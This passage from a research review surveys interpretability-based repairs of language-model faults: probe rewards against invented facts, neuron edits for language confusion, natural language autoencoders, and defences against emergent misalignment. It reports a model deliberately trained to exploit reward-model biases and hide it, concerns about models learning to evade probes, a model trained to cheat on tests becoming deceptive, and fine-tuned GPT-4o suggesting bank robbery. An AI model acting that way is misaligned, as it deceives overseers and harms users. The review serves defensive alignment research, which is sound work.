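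The researchers didn't train a model with Gemini's judgements as the reward, so it is unknown how much quality is lost by using the cheaper probes. They did compare the probes with Gemma's own written judgements. For each false claim the probes caught, the original model wrote 256 responses, and either the probes or Gemma chose the best. The probes' choices properly corrected or retracted the claim in about 34 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for Gemma's. In an earlier version of the experiment, training on Gemma's written judgements made the model invent more facts.

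The probes were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma was only given instructions, so this is weaker evidence than it looks for reading activity instead of asking the model. A fairer test would compare the probes with a judge trained on the same labels but given only the text.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the examples used to train the reward probes reduced false claims less than reinforcement learning did. With the detection probes running, the fine-tuned model made 39.4 per cent fewer false claims than the original model, while the model trained by reinforcement learning made 58 per cent fewer. Without the detection probes, the fine-tuned model made no fewer false claims than the original. Prasad and colleagues ran this test only once, but it compares the probe-based reward with ordinary training on much the same information, which few studies of neuron-level repairs do.

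### Could training spoil the signal?

A common objection to this kind of training is that the model may learn to evade the probe. If a probe detects false claims from the model's activity, and training rewards the model when the probe detects none, the model could keep inventing facts but represent them in a way the probe misses. Developers would then have a dishonest model and one less tool for detecting the problem.

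Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the trained model's text, so the trained model can earn a higher reward only by changing what it writes, not by changing its internal activity alone. In addition, the probes that detect false claims during use never served as rewards.

Their results support this reply. The detection probes detected about 62 per cent of false claims in the original model and 61 per cent in the trained one. The reward probes also selected corrections about equally well when applied to the trained model's activity instead of the frozen copy's.

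Even with a frozen copy, the model may find wording that gets a high score for a bad correction. Gemini graded the corrections separately, and more of them were good after training, so the model had learned more than how to score well on the probes. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so its grades and the probes may share some mistakes. The researchers checked samples by hand, and they acknowledge that longer training could still teach the model to evade the probes.

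### Repairing errors in reasoning

Other researchers have looked for the causes of false answers in much smaller parts of a model. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) linked invented facts to individual neurons. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing such small parts could repair a wider range of errors, using school mathematics and medical questions. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, they compared their repair with LoRA on the same data.

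The researchers use rows of the weight matrices in the MLP blocks as their units. They first look for rows that, when switched off, correct wrong answers without spoiling right ones. They refine the selection by letting the model write several answers to each question and rewarding selections that lead to good ones. Finally, they switch the selected rows back on and fine-tune only those, about 1.4 to 1.5 per cent of the total.

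On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B from 80 to 91 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for LoRA. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised accuracy from 73 to 77 per cent, while LoRA lowered it to 50 per cent. LoRA is widely used, and training with it on corrected answers shouldn't normally do so much damage, so poor settings may explain much of the gap on Llama. The gap on Qwen is only three points and comes from a single run.

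Liu and colleagues used a much better random control than most studies do. For four types of error, they started from ten random selections of the same size and optimised them in the same way. Switching off the resulting rows gave average accuracies between 0 and 13.5 per cent, compared with 90 to 95 per cent for RESCUE. But they didn't fine-tune the random selections. In the unlearning experiments by Lee and colleagues, training random weights worked about as well as training the supposedly responsible ones, and the same could be true of this repair.

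The effect of switching off the rows also depended partly on how the researchers worded the problems. In Qwen, switching off the rows linked to one type of error raised accuracy from 2 to 93 per cent on the original problems. When the researchers reworded the problems without changing the mathematics, switching off the same rows raised accuracy only from 28 to 42 per cent.

The medical results raise more doubts about what the repair fixed. Qwen's accuracy on the questions collected for the repair rose from 3 to 78.5 per cent, but that set included the questions used for training. On the separate medical benchmark, it rose only from 59 to 60 per cent, the same as with LoRA. The medical repair also raised Qwen's score in school mathematics from 80 to 86 per cent, and LoRA training on the medical questions raised it to 85. More than half of the gain from the mathematics repair could therefore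 be achieved without training on any mathematical errors. Both kinds of training may have taught the model something more general, such as how to set out a short answer in the required format.

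## Stopping answers in the wrong language

Answers in the wrong language are easier to measure than flattery or invented facts, because a program can identify the language of each line. In open models, researchers have tried to prevent such answers by finding and changing individual neurons. Anthropic found a similar fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and used the model's internal activity to trace it to badly prepared training data.

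### Switching off 100 neurons in Llama 3

Llama 3 8B often replies in English to questions in other languages. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, measured this with ordinary questions in 15 languages. On average, 39.9 per cent of the model's lines were in the right language, compared with 98.0 per cent for a version fine-tuned on multilingual conversations.

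Much of the fault depended on one token, the first in the wrong language. When the researchers replaced it with the token that the multilingual version had chosen, Llama 3 often continued in the right language, and accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent. They also estimated which words were most likely at each layer just before the switch. In the middle layers, these were mostly English, whatever the language of the question. Words in the user's language became more likely than English ones in the last few layers when the model answered correctly, but not when it failed.

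To find the neurons behind the wrong token, they scored each one by

log p(token, with the neuron's contribution) − log p(token, without it).

If a neuron raises the probability of the English token from 0.2 to 0.3, its score is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Most of the high-scoring neurons were in the final layers. The researchers then tried three ways of choosing 100 neurons to set to zero: those that most often ranked among the top 300, those with the highest total scores, and those whose scores fell most from Llama 3 to its multilingual version. The third was meant to spare neurons that both versions need. The table shows the percentage of lines in the right language, with an average over the 14 non-English languages.

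| Method | Average | Portuguese | Chinese | Turkish | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 74.3 | 24.0 | 37.6 | 17.4 | 23.5 |
| Most often in the top 300 | 35.8 | 75.1 | 22.1 | 36.5 | 19.3 | 23.1 |
| Highest total score | 67.1 | 93.4 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 53.5 | 33.3 |
| Largest fall in score | 77.8 | 97.1 | 89.4 | 57.3 | 50.0 | 40.3 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 97.9 | 99.8 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 95.8 | 100.0 |

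Editing 100 neurons more than doubled accuracy, a large effect, and the first set's failure shows that the choice of neurons mattered. But the edit came within five percentage points of multilingual fine-tuning in only three of the 14 languages, and in Korean it left most lines in the wrong language. These results contradict Nie and colleagues' conclusion that the edit matches multilingual fine-tuning for most languages. The best selection method also requires the multilingual version, so anyone who can use that method already has a better fix.

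The side effects were small on average. Accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 46.4 to 44.9 per cent, and accuracy at recognising positive and negative reviews barely changed. XNLI accuracy shifted more in some languages. Vietnamese fell from 46 to 37 per cent and Russian from 37 to 30, which is below the 33 per cent expected from guessing, while Turkish rose from 46 to 52. The repair also worked on new inputs, with accuracy of about 74 per cent on one collection of questions when the neurons were chosen from another.

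Nie and colleagues didn't compare the edit with editing 100 random neurons or with instructing the model to answer in the user's language. Llama users could also more simply switch to the next release, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 98.8 per cent without any repair.

### Making a model write Chinese

In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did compare their method with a prompt. They looked for a very small set of units that would keep Gemma 2 2B writing in Chinese. Their "neurons" come from a replacement model, which imitates parts of Gemma with components that are easier to interpret, so these units are closer to features than to ordinary neurons. The search has four steps.

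1. They make small changes to a prompt and record each unit's activation and its contribution to the next token.
2. They multiply each unit's highest recorded activation by 6.5 to get the value at which they will hold it.
3. Starting with the largest contributors, they add units one at a time. They keep a unit only if holding it preserves the wanted output on more of the changed prompts, and stop once the output survives on 90 per cent of them.
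4. They drop any unit that the set can do without.

The researchers ran this search on four Chinese prompts, and a second language model judged whether the output met the requirement. They then held the chosen units at their target values while Gemma completed English sentences from CounterFact. The table compares this method with using a prompt and with holding the five units that contributed most, without the further search.

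| Method | Output in Chinese | Similarity in meaning | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest contributors held | 14.8% | 0.218 | 332 |
| Prompt | 60.4% | 0.244 | 1,162 |
| WASD | 89.4% | 0.287 | 251 |

WASD clearly gave better control over the language, but its advantage in quality is less certain. The similarity score compares the English opening with the Chinese continuation, so even a good continuation may not score high. The margins of error on that score also overlap for WASD and the prompt. For the prompt's perplexity, the margin of error is larger than the figure itself, which suggests that a few very bad outputs raised the average. WASD's perplexity of 251 is also high for fluent text.

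The prompt may have been a weak baseline because Gemma 2 2B is small, and a larger model might follow the instruction. Holding the units makes the model write Chinese to everyone, but a fix for language confusion has to match each user's language. Yu and colleagues tested only one target language and didn't compare their units with a dense direction for Chinese.

### Language neurons don't make a model better at a language

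If some neurons are specific to Hindi, strengthening them might help a model use in Hindi what it has learned in English. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this idea with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters. One of their two ways of finding language neurons measures how often each neuron is active in each language. It divides these rates by their sum to get shares pₗ, one for each language l, and calculates the entropy

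H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

A neuron active on 45 per cent of Hindi text and 2.5 per cent each of English and French text has activation shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which give an entropy of about 0.39. A neuron equally active in all three languages has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10. Low entropy marks neurons that respond mainly to a few languages.

Mondal and colleagues fine-tuned the models on English examples and tested them in other languages, holding the target language's neurons at typical, high, low or zero values. On XNLI, Llama's accuracy in Urdu rose from 70.0 to at most 70.4 per cent, and in Vietnamese every change lowered it. Some changes did severe damage. Holding the Chinese neurons at high values, for example, cut the share of exactly right answers on a reading test from 56 to 3 per cent. They suggest that the neurons are polysemantic, so overwriting them also removes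 information needed for the task.

Fine-tuning the language neurons together with the attention layers didn't help either, and fine-tuning randomly chosen neurons instead gave similar results. A neuron can therefore help determine which language a model writes in even if fine-tuning it doesn't improve the model's ability in that language.

Other neurons might be more useful for stopping answers in the wrong language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that some neurons move a model's activity between areas used for particular languages and an area those languages share. Many of these neurons aren't specific to one language, so a search for language-specific neurons would miss them. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) uses neurons shared between languages to choose a language as a bridge between two others,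 which doesn't require editing the neurons.

### English prompts answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. In one example, the model answered in Russian after a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, unable to sleep and in despair, while their mother slept in the next room.

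The model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word "vodka" does not seem to explain the mistake. They examined the model's activity with a method that describes activations in words, which the system card calls an activation oracle. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later explained the method in full in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

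A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation vector h, taken from one layer at one token, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ, which should be as close to h as possible. The error is the squared distance

‖h − ĥ‖².

Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error, and teaches the reconstructor to recover the original vectors from them. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. For example, if h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If 0.08 is also the average error, and guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.4, the fraction is 1 − 0.08/0.4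 = 0.8. The paper's autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both parts on text that Claude Opus 4.5 has described. They ask Claude what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage, so the autoencoder learns its initial style and content from another model's guesses.

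Other researchers have traced misaligned answers to individual features, but this method, like a probe, reads the whole activation vector and doesn't identify any single neuron or feature. A probe tests for something chosen in advance, whereas the verbaliser's output can include something nobody thought to look for.

### From the explanations to the training data

In the vodka example, the explanations mentioned Russian before the model had reached the word "vodka". At "sitting", the explanation described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the explanations mentioned the new language long before the model wrote in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

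The model seemed to be looking for signs of the user's "real" native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that it had learned this from fine-tuning examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Such examples would teach the model to guess the original language from small traces in the English. They later found training examples like this.

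This was useful diagnostic work, but neither the paper nor the system card shows that correcting the data removed the fault. They don't report how often the fault occurred before and after any correction, or compare models trained with and without the faulty examples. The system card says the fault occurred in earlier versions, but other changes in training could have reduced it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, states that the data caused the fault, while the paper claims only that the data supported the researchers' hypothesis.

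The system card reports that an autoencoder feature representing Russia also became active at the word "next", before "vodka" appeared and at the same point where the written explanation first mentioned Russian. A researcher who had looked at that feature alone could have formed the same suspicion. The written explanation added the idea that the prompt might be a translation, which points more directly to the fault in the data.

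A simpler search might also have found the examples. A language detector, like the one Nie and colleagues used, could list every training example with an English prompt and an answer in another language. Someone would then have to separate the faulty examples from legitimate ones, such as requests for a translation. Anthropic doesn't report trying this, so we don't know how much time the explanations saved.

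The method can also change behaviour directly. Someone edits an explanation, converts the original and edited versions back into activations, and steers the model with the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced references to a rabbit with ones to a mouse in the explanation of a half-finished rhyme. The model changed its rhyme to fit in only about half of the attempts, and some of the new lines were odd. They didn't apply the method to language switching, where correcting the examples would address the suspected cause.

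### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested how well natural language autoencoders help find the cause of a fault when that cause is already known. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly. Its training text included invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. One supposed bias favoured recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes.

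An automated investigator based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out why the model behaved this way. It could always talk to the model, and in some runs it could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. The researchers trained both autoencoders on general text that didn't include the invented documents. To succeed, the investigator had to find that the model knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models, not just list the model's odd habits.

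Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of runs with natural language autoencoders, and in less than 3 per cent without them. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help with any combination of tools. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Here, splitting activity into features gave less useful information than reading the whole vector. This may not apply to every sparse autoencoder, because investigators in earlier work succeeded with one trained on the same documents as the model.

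Plain data search sometimes made both tools unnecessary. When the investigator could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found them almost at once. Natural language autoencoders didn't help in that case and were almost a distraction. When the investigator could search all the training data, it did worse because it mostly searched the later training stages, which didn't contain the documents. In that setting, the autoencoders' explanations raised its success rate.

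The advantage without training data also depended on the natural language autoencoder's starting weights and the layer it was trained on. It started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. When the researchers trained one on a later layer, its explanations named particular biases but not reward models. The explanations also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the investigator found. Even in the favourable setting, the method failed in at least 85 per cent of runs, and the experiment stopped at diagnosis without repairing the model.

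### Invented details

Natural language autoencoders often produce false statements about the text the model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than those about names or quotations. Statements that recurred at several tokens were also more likely to be true. The evidence on language switching was therefore of the more reliable kind, because it came from a theme that recurred throughout five conversations. In the Russian case, a separate feature also supported it.

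Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four open-model autoencoders that Anthropic had released. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in their explanations contradicted the text or had no support in it. The explanations still had some use, since another language model, given only the explanation, could answer questions about the text's topic, grammar and other properties with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy. The count of unsupported claims also includes claims about things that the model inferred. For example, "The user is Russian" had no support in the vodka prompt, even though it was the important clue.

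More training may not solve the problem of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, the explanations became more informative but also contained more unsupported claims and badly written passages. Training rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true.

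An experiment on how these autoencoders start, which Lek and colleagues discuss, gives the strongest reason for caution. The researchers trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B in the usual way and another on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. The two explained almost the same fraction of variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6 per cent of the usual autoencoder's claims were plausible given the text, compared with 0.7 per cent for the one trained on false descriptions. A good reconstruction score is therefore no evidence that an explanation is true. The false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly, which may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. Qwen2.5 7B is a small model, and the results for Claude Opus 4.6 were considerably better.

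Some of these errors may be avoidable. Lek and colleagues rewarded explanations for narrowing down the range of activations that could fit them, rather than for leading to one reconstructed vector. This kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, substantially improved accuracy by adding a short final stage of training that used another model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague.

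Bazzani and Mossing also tested something close to the Opus 4.6 fault, guessing a writer's native language from an English essay. Qwen3 8B did this better from explanations of its own activations than from the essay, so the explanations revealed knowledge that the model couldn't otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better just by reading the essay. For a strong model, asking another model to read the prompt is a strong alternative to interpreting activations, and it takes far fewer resources. The other model could detect traces of Russian in a prompt, but not whether the model being tested had responded to them.

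The method also takes too much computation for some uses. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so using it on every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Developers can use it to investigate a few strange answers, as Anthropic did, but not to check every answer while a model is training. Sparse autoencoders and probes take little enough computation that they might be usable for such checks.

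## Reversing broad misalignment caused by narrow training

A model can learn behavior that its training examples don't show. Anthropic suspected this had happened when Claude answered English prompts in Russian. Emergent misalignment is a more alarming case, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow field starts to behave badly in unrelated fields. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

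OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example with more ordinary training data. When a user who needs money quickly asks for ten ideas, the original GPT-4o suggests freelance work, while a version fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance starts its list with robbing a bank.

### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for features that connect narrow training to broad misalignment. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong answers in one of eight other fields, such as health or law. They then used a second model to count how many of each copy's answers to 44 open-ended questions showed malicious intent or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every field, while training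 on correct answers did not.

Their search for the responsible features had four steps.

1. They ran the model on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the activity of 2.1 million autoencoder features in a middle layer.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at the same strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
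4. For each of the 40, they tried a range of strengths and used the highest that kept incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less. They then selected the ten features with the strongest effect.

The strongest feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and villains in amateur fiction. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a character without limits. Wang and colleagues call this feature the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

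When the researchers turned the toxic persona feature up in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comic-book villain. Turning it down in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. OpenAI reports that this almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, put the reduction from this kind of steering at about 85 per cent. That is a large effect for one direction, but the method allowed up to a tenth of answers to be incoherent, and OpenAI compares such steering to a "blunt instrument".

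The feature also helps explain why training a model on bad car advice makes it misaligned in other areas. When Wang and colleagues increased the feature's activation in the original model, it got better at predicting the wrong training answers in every field and worse at predicting almost all of the correct ones. Training can therefore fit the bad examples easily by strengthening a character that the model had already learned from ordinary text, which also brings out that character's other habits.

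Researchers could also reach this explanation without an autoencoder. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" after reinforcement learning had rewarded them for bad answers. Wang and colleagues also describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who found a dense direction for misalignment without an autoencoder. Adding it made a good model misaligned, and ablating it made several misaligned models less so. The autoencoder added readable labels. Wang and colleagues say it led them to useful hypotheses faster than simpler methods did, but they didn't measure this.

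### An early warning

Developers might also be able to use the same feature to detect misalignment before it appears in the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Misalignment appeared on their test when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, or when 75 per cent of the code was insecure. With only 5 per cent incorrect answers, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, while the misalignment score was still zero.

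It was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the 44 questions too, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

These results are somewhat biased in the feature's favour, because the researchers had chosen it using models they knew to be misaligned. In a harder test, they ranked features by how much they changed on the training examples alone, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and three of the sarcasm features were also in the top 100. Someone reading through the list would probably have noticed them, but would still have needed steering experiments to learn which ones mattered. The feature also doesn't give a warning in every case. Its activation hardly changed when training on some sets of human-written answers made GPT-4o both incoherent and mildly misaligned, which Wang and colleagues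 think is a different fault.

### A hundred and twenty good examples

Wang and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy of training the misaligned model on good answers. When they took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original fault, reduced misalignment to 0.5 per cent.

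It would be hard to find a better repair than this. It needs no autoencoder, whereas OpenAI's took 136 billion tokens of text to train, and it worked better on this model than a method that leaves some answers incoherent. But the repair wasn't quite complete, because on a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The toxic persona feature also stayed somewhat more active than before in the model retrained on health advice, and that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

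### Two follow-up studies

The ranking by change in activity has two weaknesses. A feature can become much more active without affecting the answer, and the ranking requires a good and a bad version of the same model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced it with an estimate of each feature's effect ("latent" is another word for feature). For one token, the estimate is

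δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d),

where a is the layer's activity, ā its average over many prompts, d the feature's direction, and g the slope of the model's error on a given answer with respect to a. A high δ means that setting the feature to its average would make that answer less likely.

Suppose the value along a feature's direction is currently 5 and averages 1, and the slope along that direction is −0.2 for a bad answer. Then δ is −0.2 × (1 − 5) = 0.8. If the slope for a good answer to the same prompt is 0.1, δ is 0.1 × (1 − 5) = −0.4. The difference of 1.2 indicates that the feature favours the bad answer. Marks and colleagues used much the same estimate to find the features behind a biased classifier.

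Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this difference over 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on false health information. The top 100 features by this measure included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activity, and the average effect was larger. The researchers also showed the typical effect of randomly chosen features, a control missing from the main results of the first study.

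They then repeated the search on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, a form of sycophancy called undesirable validation. The same feature came first in both searches. It responds to angry political argument, and turning it up raised misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. This feature seems to represent a provocative style as much as an evil persona, which complicates the explanation that a toxic character causes misalignment. Attribution made the search more accurate and usable on a single model, but the study doesn't test whether attribution leads to a better repair than retraining.

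The second follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the other end of the original ranking, the 1,000 features that training on bad advice had weakened most. Several of these respond to advice and explanations. Strengthening them made misaligned models behave better, but weakening many of them in the original model caused little misalignment. Unlike the toxic persona feature, which drives bad behaviour, they seem to protect against it.

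The feature that had weakened most is especially active at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in every misaligned model OpenAI tested. This worked much better than suppressing the toxic persona, and it is the first fix here to come close to retraining. It also worked on models trained in several fields, while Wang and colleagues had tested retraining only on the insecure-code model. But the feature has to be restored every time the model runs, and OpenAI didn't compare this fix with a prompt reminding the model that it is a helpful assistant.

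### Removing directions while the model learns

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) used concept ablation fine-tuning to try to prevent the damage rather than retrain the model afterwards. Someone first identifies directions in the model's activity that represent unwanted concepts, for instance by reading autoencoder features. The method ablates these directions during fine-tuning, so training can't use the concepts and has to fit the examples in some other way. Developers then run the finished model without the ablation.

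Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) write in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, with 24 and 32 billion parameters. They note that it needs an autoencoder for each model and a person to interpret the autoencoder's features.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) includes a good control for this kind of fix. Removing a small set of persona directions throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment entirely, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. The persona directions overlapped with one that represents the model's normal assistant character. Misalignment was still zero when the researchers excluded this overlap from what they removed, which suggests that the fix did not work merely by damaging that character.

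The method has worked less well on other side effects of narrow training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tried it on models whose activity revealed the subject of their fine-tuning even when they processed unrelated text. The method reduced these traces only modestly.

The strongest case for using features in a repair is BLOCK-EM. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after training on bad financial advice. They tested features by steering, as OpenAI had done, and chose 20 out of about 131,000. They then trained the original model again with an added penalty. For a feature that the bad advice strengthens, the penalty is

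max(0, f − f₀)²,

where f is the feature's activity in the model being trained and f₀ its activity in a frozen copy of the original on the same text. If f₀ is 2, the penalty is 1 when f reaches 3, and zero when f drops to 1. For features that bad advice weakens, the signs are reversed. A number λ sets how much the penalty counts against the ordinary training objective.

Without the penalty, 40 per cent of answers to new questions were misaligned. A moderate λ halved that share with almost no side effects, and a very large λ reduced it to 2.8 per cent but made 12 per cent of answers incoherent. When the researchers also froze all the layers after the one with the penalty, misalignment fell from 38 to 3 per cent and incoherence hardly rose.

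The 20 features from financial advice also worked in six other fields. At one setting, misalignment fell by 93 per cent on average, incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the narrow bad advice that the models were trained to give became only 4 per cent less frequent. The last figure matters because a defence could also reduce misalignment by stopping the model from learning anything.

The choice of features mattered. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, but this is a weak control, because a feature that training wouldn't have strengthened anyway never incurs the penalty. In a more convincing comparison, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised the 20 features whose activity had changed most, without first testing them by steering, and misalignment fell only part of the way.

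After more passes over the same data, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. A new search found other features in the same layer that could now steer the behaviour, and adding them to the penalty kept misalignment lower. The model had evidently learned another way to represent much the same thing, which is a risk for any fix that blocks a short list of units.

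### Persona vectors and methods that ignore the model's internals

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, don't require an autoencoder. To get an "evil" vector, researchers have a model answer questions twice, once when prompted to be evil and once when prompted to be helpful. The vector is the difference in the model's average activity between the two sets of answers, so it is a dense direction.

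Preventative steering adds this vector during fine-tuning, which sounds backwards. Suppose the bad examples are easiest to predict when the model's activity shifts by 5 units in the evil direction. Ordinary training would change the weights to produce that shift. If the researchers add the 5 units themselves, the weights don't have to change to produce the shift, and it disappears when they stop adding the vector.

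Inoculation prompting does something similar with words. The developer puts an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example and leaves it out when people use the model. The bad behaviour then becomes tied to the instruction. Two 2025 papers share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. One reports that this single sentence almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from three data sets, without weakening the narrow behaviour. The other describes a toy case in which researchers trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief, with a prompt that asked for brief ones. The model became almost as playful as it did after ordinary training, but learned very little of the brevity.

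Developers can also use two older defences, mixing good examples into the training data or penalising the model for drifting from its original predictions. The usual measure of drift is KL divergence, which is zero when the trained model gives each possible next token the same probability as the original model does.

Kaczér and colleagues compared all of these in a 2026 machine-learning conference paper. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. The table shows their results as percentages, averaged over the four data sets. Higher is better in the last column, which shows how often the model gave bad answers in the field it was trained on.

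| Method | Misaligned answers elsewhere | Incoherent answers elsewhere | Bad answers in the trained field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning without a defence | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| 5% random good examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| 5% selected good examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

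Preventative steering left the fewest misaligned answers, but training with selected good examples left almost as few and interfered much less with the narrow task. Kaczér and colleagues chose answers to which an aligned model assigns much higher probability than several misaligned models do. They excluded refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent. This selection method requires misaligned models for comparison but doesn't use their internal activity.

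Further tests found more side effects. With the KL penalty, the model learned to answer questions in Faroese but couldn't learn arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings. Preventative steering did serious harm in reinforcement learning, which normally raised a smaller Qwen model's score on school mathematics from 66 to 91 per cent. When the researchers added the evil vector at the strength they had used for the table, the score fell to 38 per cent instead. Inoculation prompting and mixing in good examples did no harm in this test.

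Inoculation did much worse in this comparison than in the work that introduced it. Kaczér and colleagues found it effective in a 32-billion-parameter model, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite a drop from about 20 to 3 per cent in GPT-4.1 mini. The second *Inoculation Prompting* paper found that the method works better when the prompt brings out the behaviour more strongly before training, so a small model that plays an evil assistant badly may benefit less.

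Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found that BLOCK-EM balanced safety and learning better than the KL penalty, inoculation prompting and preventative steering. They didn't try mixing in good examples, and Kaczér and colleagues didn't try blocking features, so the two best methods haven't been compared directly. Comparing percentages from the two papers can't settle which is better. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that misalignment rates depend heavily on the questions, the judge and the thresholds.

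The choice of good examples may matter as much as the method. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mixed in training examples of a model reporting on itself. On one data set, this protected GPT-4.1 better than ordinary good examples or inoculation did.

Developers can also stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, each from two random starts, and only two became misaligned both times. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the model had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task by the last checkpoint without a significant loss of alignment. Stopping in time requires testing throughout training with a test that can detect misalignment.

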